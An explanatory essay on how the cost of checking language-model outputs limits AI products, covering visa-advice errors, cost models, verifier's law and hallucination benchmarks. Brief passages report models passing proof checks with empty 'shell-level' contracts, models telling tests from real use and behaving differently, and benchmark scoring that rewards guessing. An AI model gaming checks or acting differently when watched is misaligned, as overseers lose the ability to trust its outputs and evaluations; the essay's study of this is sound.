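# Checking language model outputs: how the cost of verification limits useful products

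## The problem: answers that are cheap to produce and costly to check

Language models produce text, including answers to questions, software code and long reports, in seconds and at very little cost. A person usually needs longer to check whether an answer is right, and may lack the knowledge to do so, which is often why they asked. Some engineers, analysts and economists argue that this difference, more than any lack of ability in the models, limits the products that companies can build on them.

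In *Building AI products* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans described spending an hour on the online application for a visa to India and then asking ChatGPT what the process involved. The reply was well written, but most of its points were partly or completely wrong. Evans could see the errors because he had just filled in the form. People normally ask before applying, when they have nothing to compare the reply with.

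Other travellers have asked an AI about visas before a trip and received wrong answers. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, got stuck at an airport and missed a conference after relying on ChatGPT's answer that he needed no visa, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (OECD, 2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. The travel writer Daniel Ross describes a similar experience in *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding*. On the morning of a flight from Medellín, he typed a question into Google, and the AI-written answer was that British citizens could visit Honduras without a visa. When the airline's check-in agent asked him for one, Ross opened the British government's travel page at the desk and found that he did need a visa, and that only an embassy could issue it. He put his losses at $457. In May 2026, *iVisa warns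 travellers over AI visa advice after border snag* (Salivio, 2026) reported a similar case at a land crossing between Vietnam and Cambodia, though that story came from a company that sells visa services.

These anecdotes don't show how often such answers are wrong, but they do show how much more an error can cost than the check that would have caught it. Ross could have read the government page for free in a few minutes. Sahin (2026), in *The Cost of a Denied Boarding is More Than You Think*, projects that one denied boarding costs the airline alone between $2,300 and $16,000. The low end applies to problems that staff catch early and handle well. The range comes from a model, and Sahin's employer, the airline trade body IATA, markets a document-checking tool.

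### Why fluent text is no sign of truth

Developers build a language model by adjusting a program until it is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The same process produces both true and false sentences, with the same grammar and assured tone. Evans described models as extremely good at producing what a good answer would probably look like.

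People who write well about a subject have usually had to learn something about it, so readers have long treated polished writing as weak evidence of knowledge. A language model needs no extra work to produce polished text, and it does so whether or not the content is right. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, whatever its cause in training.

Many current products are agents. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defined an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools might search the web, edit files or send messages. The surrounding software feeds the result of each step back to the model, which produces the next step, until the goal is met or the loop stops. An agent's output therefore includes actions it has already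 taken, and anyone checking it may have to reconstruct a long series of steps. Willison also objected to treating agents as replacement staff, arguing that only a person can be accountable for a result.

### What counts as checking

Verification, or checking, means establishing whether an output is correct for its intended use. The verifier may be a person, a suite of software tests, a proof checker or another model. The verification cost is the time, expertise and money that checking takes. A false acceptance is a wrong output that the verifier passes as right. Ross made a false acceptance by the pool, and the check-in agent, a better verifier with better information, caught it hours later.

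The definition has to include the intended use, because the same text can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. In January 2025, Evans asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980 (*Are better models better?*). The census figure is 21,982. "About twenty thousand" would be correct for a talk on vanished jobs but wrong for a table of census data, which is closer to what Evans wanted. ChatGPT first gave a specific number with no source, and it was wrong. When he pointed it to the census, it gave a different wrong number with a link to the correct document. Uploading the document did not help either.

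The error bothered Evans less than the fact that he couldn't tell whether the number was right without doing the whole lookup himself. A reader can judge from the text alone whether an output is plausible, but checking whether it is correct requires something outside the text, such as the census table or the form on the Indian government's website.

A specification describes what a correct output must do, so that a verifier can check the output against it. It may be a list of tests, a formula or a paragraph of instructions. A specification makes checking much easier, but it may not match what the user wants. For example, a traveller going abroad to give a paid lecture can ask about tourist visas, receive an accurate answer and still be turned away.

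The same gap appears even in formal proof, the strictest kind of checking. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), four language models turned plain-English requirements for 164 programming exercises into C programs with formal specifications, and a proof tool checked whether each program met its specification. Some programs passed only against "shell-level" contracts, which look like specifications but capture little of the requirement. A contract for a sorting function might require only that the function never read outside the list it receives. A function that sorts nothing could satisfy that contract, and the proof would be valid. The researchers therefore score proof success and agreement with the requirements separately, and they found that a model can produce more proofs and more empty contracts at the same time. Passing a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure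 is called gaming, whether or not it is intentional.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating verification as the limit on useful products runs as follows.

1. Outputs are wrong often enough to matter.
2. Wrong outputs do not look different from right ones.
3. Someone must therefore check an output before relying on it.
4. Checking does not get cheaper as fast as generating does.

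It follows that models are most useful where checks are cheap or errors are tolerable.

What counts as "often enough" depends on the use, but recent results for questions like Ross's are not reassuring. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave ten models with web search 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. The scoring was strict. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a response counted only if it selected all the correct options and no others. The researchers also capped how much each model could search, and the models date from early 2026 or before. Still, people act on answers to questions like these, and the ten models' average accuracy fell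 from 66% for federal matters to 57% for local ones.

The wrong options in that test also illustrate the second premise. Many of them repeat the content of a government page with a threshold, deadline or condition changed. A reader cannot detect such an error from the wording alone, and as Evans's census link showed, a genuine source beside a claim does not establish that the claim is correct. Error rates therefore tend to obscure how much checking is needed, because a reader who cannot tell which one of ten answers is wrong has to check all ten.

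The third premise is a rule of prudence, and it follows from the other two only if acting on a wrong output would have serious consequences. Some early products were designed so that it would not. In 2023 Phillip Carter described an assistant at the software company Honeycomb that turned people's questions into query filters. Willison highlighted that users could undo whatever the model produced and that none of it destroyed anything, so a wrong query wasted only a few seconds. Much of the disagreement about how far verification limits products is about how many tasks can be designed so that mistakes are this harmless.

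The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because tasks differ so much. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that a sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but learning whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also noted that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, which they can reuse for any number of outputs. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that models, somewhat like people, are better at recognising a correct fact than at recalling it, which is another reason not to assume that checking always takes more work than answering.

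Prose full of factual claims often costs more to check than to produce. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had models write misinformation articles and estimated what an AI agent spent on fact-checking them. With the two cheapest models, an article cost about a tenth of a cent to write and more than 20 cents to check. On average, web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Twenty cents is not much money, and misinformation is presumably harder to check than honest work. The figures also describe the ratio at one moment, so they don't show whether it is changing.

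The trend is clearest where a person does the checking, because an expert's hour does not get cheaper when computing does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on that contrast. The software researcher Martin Monperrus, writing about AI-written papers and the time needed to review them, reduces it to a rule that we should never pair "an infinite producer with a finite checker". His remedy is to automate the verification too. Where a machine does the checking, the cost of checking may well fall along with the cost of generating, so the premise that checking stays expensive while generation gets cheaper is much less secure.

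### Where the argument came from

The argument took shape in 2024 among people deciding what to sell. That April, in *Notes on how to use LLMs in your product*, Will Larson told other software builders that they could estimate how often a large language model (LLM) would be right by running it on a set of known questions, but could not know whether a given response was accurate. They therefore had to either accept some errors or have a person validate each response.

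Larson's example was a mortgage application. In the usual version, the applicant types in income and savings, then uploads paperwork, and staff compare the two. In his version, the applicant uploads the paperwork first, a model extracts the figures, and the applicant confirms or corrects them. Staff review only the corrections and the cases that a separate set of rules marks as high-risk. Larson judged the two versions about equally hard to build. His version saves staff time by moving the check to applicants, who can do it most easily because they generally know what they earn. He also noticed that the person who validates a response takes on the legal responsibility for it. For example, a programmer who accepts insecure code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, is responsible for the resulting breach.

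Evans, writing two months after Larson, focused more on what the user sees. A page of search links suggests that the answer is probably in one of them, whereas a chatbot presents one answer as the right one, and the screen doesn't show which questions it handles badly. He proposed narrower products, with buttons and forms that make clear what a person can sensibly ask. By January 2025 he was applying the same argument to the market. He argued that software development and marketing had adopted the technology early because mistakes in those fields are generally easy to see or test for, and marketing copy often has no wrong answer. He could not use a model at all for questions that had a wrong answer and were outside his expertise.

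Also in 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from reliability in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. An AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable of the task, but it will fail as a product because people expect software to work every time. They wrote that users would need some way to step in, which is hard to provide in a task like booking flights without interrupting people too often. In a post that Willison quoted the following May, Narayanan wrote that an error-prone model still helps if checking its output is faster than doing the work.

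These writers disagreed about whether the problem would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the techniques that had reached 90% were unlikely to reach 100%, while Evans thought nobody knew. They were all describing GPT-4-generation models, and models have since become far more capable. Models now routinely search the web as they answer, which changes the kind of mistake they make. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes hallucinations as less common than before. It adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, which makes Larson's advance estimates of accuracy less dependable. Evans has also shifted his emphasis. His slides from May, *AI eats the world* (2026), include "anything where verification is scalable" in a list of what AI can automate.

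So the premises need testing again on current models. The first seems the most likely to fail, since better models most directly reduce error rates. But a lower error rate does not reduce the need to check proportionally. When one answer in five is wrong, a reader who checks everything soon finds a mistake, which is a reason to keep checking. When one in five hundred is wrong, the same reader has to check many answers to find each error and will be tempted to stop. That is reasonable for a dinner recipe but much less so for a visa.

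## What checking costs and when it pays

Whether a person can reasonably stop checking depends on how long a check takes, how often it finds an error and how much damage an uncaught error does. A small model illustrates the trade-off, using invented numbers that are all in minutes of somebody's time.

### A worked example

An analyst needs a short brief. Writing it by hand takes *t* = 60 minutes. Prompting a language model takes *g* = 2 minutes, and checking the draft takes *v* = 15. The draft is right with probability *p*. When it is wrong, the analyst misses the error with probability *m* = 0.25. A caught error adds *r* = 60 minutes, because the analyst then writes the brief by hand. If the analyst misses the error, someone later spends *L* = 600 minutes undoing the damage.

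On average, using the model and checking its draft costs

g + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)r + mL]

The analyst always pays for the prompt and the check, and pays *r* or *L* as well if the draft is wrong. Without a check every error gets through, so the average cost is

g + (1 − p)L

| Accuracy of the model | Draft checked | Draft used unchecked | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 122 | 60 |
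| 95% | 26.75 | 32 | 60 |
| 99% | 18.95 | 8 | 60 |

At 80% accuracy the model saves four minutes on an hour's work, and only if the analyst checks. At 99% the check takes 15 minutes and prevents about four minutes of loss on average, so it no longer pays. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the general condition. Checking pays when

v < (1 − p)(1 − m)(L − r)

The right-hand side is the chance that the draft is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the saving from finding it. With these numbers, the two sides are equal at an accuracy of about 96.3%. Above that, the check isn't worth doing. Below about 78%, the analyst is better off writing the brief by hand.

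The formulas assume that the analyst never rejects a correct draft. If the analyst wrongly rejected one correct draft in ten and rewrote it, checking at 95% accuracy would take 32.45 minutes instead of 26.75, slightly more than not checking. The formulas also assume that handwritten briefs contain no errors, which overstates the analyst's accuracy. The miss rate of a quarter is a placeholder for rates that researchers have to measure.

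### The same sum with measured times

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation. They gave language models tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts in each field to compare the results with a professional's work. On a set of 220 tasks, professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do each task, while graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

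GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the professionals. But if an expert reviews each one and redoes the task by hand unless the model's version beats the human one, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times, or to 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking for new attempts. GPT-4o, an older model, beat the professionals on only 12.5% of comparisons, and with one attempt and a review, the work took longer than without a model.

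This is the formula for a checked draft with *m* set to zero and *r* equal to *t*, which assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake and that a rejected draft is worth nothing. Both assumptions are unrealistic. The first overstates the savings from using the model, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The second understates the savings. When the researchers asked more experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the human version, so an expert might have repaired it in much less than 404 minutes.

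Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and a current one would win more of these comparisons. But Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a GPT-5 that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing every result. Any further speedup would require faster or less frequent reviews.

### Rare errors that cost a great deal

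The worked example assumes that every missed error wastes the same amount of time. If a missed error instead wastes 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours), checking saves time on average until the model is wrong less than about once in 3,000 drafts. At 99% accuracy, an unchecked draft takes 602 minutes on average, including time lost to missed errors, and a checked draft takes 167.

But writing the brief by hand still takes only 60 minutes, so the analyst should not use the model, even though checking its output is far better than not checking it. A quarter of the errors get past the check, and each one loses so much time that they account for most of the total. When errors lose this much time, the quality of a check can matter more than how long it takes. If a 15-minute check missed only 1% of errors, the average would fall to about 24 minutes and the model would be worth using again.

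Most work has minor errors and a few terrible ones. The experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses for Patwardhan and colleagues rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used the result. If 3% of the analyst's errors each lose 60,000 minutes and the rest lose 600, the accuracy above which skipping the check saves time rises from 96.3% to about 99.1%. At 99%, where skipping had appeared to save 11 minutes, checking now saves a couple of minutes, because of a kind of error that the analyst may never have seen.

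Averages also don't show how much the time varies from brief to brief. In the original example, using a model with 99% accuracy without checking its output takes an average of 8 minutes per brief, because 99 out of 100 briefs take 2 minutes each and the other takes 602. A firm that produces thousands of briefs can absorb that loss, but someone applying for one visa has no other applications to spread it over.

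The error rate *p* also has to be estimated. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that to be 95% confident the error rate is below some threshold, a person needs about three divided by that threshold error-free outputs in a row. The original example requires about 80 drafts, all carefully checked and all correct. If each missed error loses 60,000 minutes, the requirement rises to about 9,000. Drafts count only if they come from the same kind of task and were checked properly. People with more to lose from an error therefore have to check more drafts before they can justify stopping.

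### How hard to look

Most real checks are partial. In Lijo's cost model, workers decide how long to look for an error, and each extra minute is assumed to find a fixed share of the errors that remain. Workers stop when another minute isn't worth its cost, which happens at the same remaining risk whether the draft was fairly reliable or very unreliable to begin with.

As the language model improves, workers who know its error rate spend less time checking, but the same share of the outputs they pass as correct still contain errors. This continues until checking is no longer worthwhile, after which further improvements in the model do reduce errors. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to clean up if missed, and that share stays at about 0.85%. The exact result depends on the assumed search pattern, and the share drifts under the other patterns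 Lijo tried.

His model's prediction about misplaced trust is better supported. With the same numbers, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value can appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings, with nine figures in each brief. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, it missed none. The experiment used a single model that was told the costs explicitly, so it is weak evidence about people, but it does show the predicted pattern of faster work with more errors.

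*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims before approving a whole document. A check that finds no errors is weaker evidence for a longer document, and the problem is worst when errors are sparse. If a report makes 100 claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it (*m* = 0.9 in the formula), even if they read those ten carefully.

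Often one person saves time by using a model and other people have to check the output. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a scientific paper's author structures its argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If ten colleagues each spend 15 minutes checking the analyst's brief, they spend 150 minutes in total, more than twice what the analyst could have saved by not writing it themselves.

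For software development, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a "Verification Tax", the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A high ratio may mean that the task is risky, the model is weak or the tests are slow. A low ratio may mean only that reviewers are approving changes without reading them, so a team that tried to minimise it could reward careless review.

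### Which tasks are easy to check

The 15-minute check was hypothetical. Real checks take anywhere from a fraction of a second to years, and for a product the important comparison is between the time it takes to check the task and the time it takes to do it. In his 2025 essay, Wei called the difference the asymmetry of verification.

Besides the sudoku, his examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do include building a website like Instagram. Engineers need years to write the code, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. He also cites BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers may take hundreds of web pages to find but far fewer to confirm. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Alongside the essay and the bison-and-broccoli diet, he quotes Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the effort of producing it. In *VEX-Bench*, the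 ratio was far higher than that for the misinformation that took the least effort to produce. Some tasks fall in the middle, such as checking someone else's data-processing program, because following it closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing a new one.

In the Instagram example, a visitor can tell in a minute that photos load, but not that the site keeps passwords safe. How easy a task is to check depends on which requirements the verifier cares about, and the easy ones are often those visible on the screen.

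Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify for training. People agree on what a good solution is. A verifier can check a solution in seconds, and can check many at once. Its verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

From this he concludes that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An automatic check can supply the scores, and if it is fast and accurate, a developer can run an enormous number of attempts and learn something from each.

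Guessing and checking also works without further training. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and scores them. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size, where a computer can measure any proposed packing.

A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can be useful if checking its output is quick and reliable enough. In a variation on the worked example, a prompt takes two minutes, each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, and a check takes six seconds and never errs. Repeating until an attempt passes takes 21 minutes on average, about a third of the time needed by hand. With a 15-minute check, the average would be 170 minutes.

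When a task's outputs are easy to check, errors do less harm. If verifier's law is right, they also become less common over time, because developers can train models on that task. But users may not have the check that developers used. A company can train a model on mathematics problems with an answer key, and a student can then give it a problem that has none.

Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and that almost all of them have the first four properties. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the record contains many easily checked tasks that AI has mastered and few hard-to-check ones to compare them with.

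### Factoring: easy to check, hard to solve

Factoring is a problem whose answers are much easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on that difference.

Factoring has Wei's first four properties but lacks the last, because a wrong guess gives no indication of how close it was. A chess program, by contrast, can learn from a game that it narrowly lost. For a task to be trainable, then, its check has to reveal partial progress as well as be easy.

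AI has helped people factor larger numbers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). It was the second record in 16 days, though the 617-digit RSA-2048 was still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported progress against older, shorter keys but none against keys of 2,048 bits or more.

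That may not last. When rumours spread in late November that AI had broken RSA, Martin (2026) called them false in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Then on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose which systems are affected, so the weaknesses could involve factoring.

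Verifier's law is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If AI solves factoring, the law gains a striking example, and if it doesn't, Wei can say that the task was never solvable. The law is therefore of limited use for predicting whether AI will solve a particular problem. A product can work with a low success rate if its outputs are easy to check, but more attempts won't help if the success rate is effectively zero.

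### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people generalise too far when they conclude from cases like sudoku that checking is easier than solving. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. P is roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make those problems easier to check than to solve. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth concludes that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which he calls a much less impressive claim.

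His counterexample is the question of whether a computer program ever stops running. Generating a program that stops is trivial, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can verify whether an arbitrary program stops.

One commenter gave a more concrete example, which reverses the factoring problem. Anyone can produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes together, but verifying that a large number supplied by someone else has that form apparently requires factoring it. The same mathematics can therefore make checking very easy or very hard, depending on whether the task is to find the primes or to recognise their product.

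The most substantial objection in the comments is that a buyer can refuse work that is hard to check. A buyer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches tall can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a buyer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. Another commenter went further and suggested that the supplier should include a proof with each answer, and that the verifier should reject any proof that is too hard to follow. For the number in the last example, the supplier only has to provide the two primes.

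One commenter doubted that the problem arises much in practice and asked for an engineering task whose solution is harder to verify than to generate. Another replied that engineers also mostly arrange to avoid such tasks. For example, it is hard to check that a stranger's web code is harmless, so most sites let users write only in a simplified format that cannot do much harm.

A commenter on Wentworth's side replied that sending back borderline work is a poor defence against someone trying to fool the verifier, because such a person looks for work that seems clearly fine but isn't. The commenter also argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that existing software is secure.

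His opponent conceded that an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in software, so a defender has to search all of it. But he thought this mattered less than it seemed, because AI systems could point out flaws, and confirming a flaw is usually quick once someone knows where to look. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once shown them. A third commenter thought a tool that finds real problems is useful, but was unconvinced because when it stops finding them, the user still doesn't know whether any are left.

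Both sides have a point, because they are describing different checks. It is usually easy to confirm that an output has a particular flaw, but a person who wants to rely on the output wants to know that it has no flaws at all, and confirming that is often much harder than doing the work. A designer can narrow the difference by making the model produce evidence for its answer in a form that is easy to check, but only to the extent that somebody can state what the evidence has to prove. The argument about people who try to fool the verifier also applies to the worked example, where it is a mistake to keep *m* fixed. If something selects outputs for their ability to pass the check, the miss rate among the remaining errors will rise.

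### An economy-wide version

The worked example concerns one person and one task. Catalini and colleagues apply a similar comparison to every task in the economy. They give each task two costs, which in simplified form are

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result shows ÷ expert's experience

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the most it would pay for safety. These two limits divide tasks into four zones.

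| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Verification cost depends in large part on how long the result takes to appear. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as part of the verification cost, reasoning that whoever approves the decision remains responsible for it throughout. Their measure is broader than the 15 minutes in the worked example, which covered only reading time.

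Growing computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, so more tasks become cheap to automate. The cost of verification depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. It may even rise, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, which firms automate first. Experts who correct a model's output also produce data that developers can use to automate more of the experts' own work. Tasks therefore drift towards the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms can cheaply produce work that they can't afford to check. Laws that make firms pay for their errors would counter this drift by raising the verification budget.

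The economists define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. They acknowledge that it can understate the problem. Suppose that 60% of tasks are worth automating, 50% are affordable to verify, and 30% are both. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but 30% of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, meaning they are worth automating but too expensive to verify. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 20% of tasks that people can afford to verify but no firm would automate.

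They use the same comparison to argue that chat, images and short pieces of code spread early because people could verify the results in seconds, a negligible effort compared with their value. As agents take on longer tasks with more at stake, verification becomes the scarce resource.

That account is plausible for images and short code, but less so for chat. A user can tell within seconds whether a reply is readable and on topic, but not whether it is right about British citizens needing a visa for Honduras. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray's summary of the paper for MIT's business school, lists summarising text among the tasks that people can check quickly. Yet checking a summary properly means reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A simpler explanation is that most early uses had a small *L*. People asked for a poem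 or a dinner idea, and a bad one did them no harm. Low stakes and quick checks would both have produced the same early products, and the paper presents no data that could show which explanation is right.

The paper is theoretical, and most of its results follow from how its equations are set up. Catalini and colleagues prove that the share of tasks worth automating approaches 100% as computing power grows without limit, but this follows mainly from their assumption that the cost of automating every task is inversely proportional to computing power. They also assume, without measuring it, that the cost of verification stays tied to human time.

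The effect of experience on the cost of checking also depends on an assumption about wages. The core equations hold the wage fixed, so more experienced experts check more cheaply. In an extension, pay rises faster than experience, so checking costs more when a more experienced expert does it.

The paper also considers using AI to verify AI. The cost of checking would then fall as computing improves, as the cost of generating does, and in theory the gap between them would close. The paper does not rely on this because a model and its checker may share the same blind spots. It represents this risk by multiplying the rate at which AI systems drift from human intentions by a penalty much larger than one. Shared blind spots are a reasonable worry, but the size of the penalty is an assumption, and the pessimistic conclusion about AI checkers depends on it.

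The paper's empirical findings come from other researchers. One is a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the claim that junior staff are losing their training, but it doesn't show that those workers would have become good verifiers, or that checking has become more expensive as a result.

The most important assumption in the paper's equations is that only verified AI work adds to production, however accurate the model is. Unverified work uses up resources and builds hidden risk to the extent that AI systems depart from what people intended. In the worked example, by contrast, an unchecked draft from a model with 99% accuracy takes 8 minutes and replaces an hour of work. Catalini and colleagues would count that draft as contributing nothing. If many real tasks resemble this example, their equations greatly overstate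 how tightly human checking limits what AI can produce.

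## Accidental errors and why they are hard to spot

The worked example used fixed rates for how often the model is wrong and how often the analyst misses the error. In practice, both rates depend on how the error arose. An accidental error is a mistake, often a wrong guess, that was not shaped by the check the output has to pass.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with Kalai's birthday in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then an advanced open model, for the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

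### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers fit a "base model" to a very large body of text. The researchers compare producing a true statement with the simpler job of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can serve as a judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the judge does badly, the model must be giving many false statements probabilities like those of true ones, so it will sometimes produce them. In simplified form, their result is

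error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

The judging error is how often the judge is wrong on an even mix of true and false statements. A judge that can only guess is wrong half the time, which puts the error rate near 100%. For birthdays, the ratio in the middle is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term concerns calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in its claims, 90% of them are right. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated base models, so this term is usually small too.

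A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The researchers use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

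Hallucination can still be avoided. A program could use a fixed list of answers and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But it would be a very poor model of human writing, and pretraining is meant to produce a good one.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains errors, and models repeat some of them. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory had no separate notion of truth. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

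In the second stage, developers turn the base model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets, on average, ten more right and 30 wrong.

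| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses when unsure ranks above an otherwise identical model that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

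This argument shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from that. Developers can also choose to train models not to guess, despite those rewards.

### How often leading models are wrong

How common errors are depends heavily on what they are counted as a share of. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall whose current version dates from October 2026, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. Under the scoring rule Artificial Analysis (2025) published, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero. Fable 5.2 was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, got 67% right and had a net score of 43 on an older set of questions, according to an earlier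 Artificial Analysis ranking.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Fable 5.1, older questions | Fable 5.2, current questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 24% | 12% |
| Answers attempted | 26% | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 73% | 57% |

Someone who already has an answer on the screen needs the middle row. The bottom row, which Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate", describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer. The name is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong.

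The newer model made half as many errors even though the company had removed questions that most models could already answer. This progress weakens the premise that outputs are wrong often enough to matter. But a 13% error rate is still high for answers that a reader plans to use unchecked. The questions are hard, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

New models don't always guess less. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that the model's hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test had risen 14 points to 50%, while its net score had improved by 7 points. The test deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Even a test that penalises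 errors can therefore reward answers that a lawyer or doctor would rather not receive.

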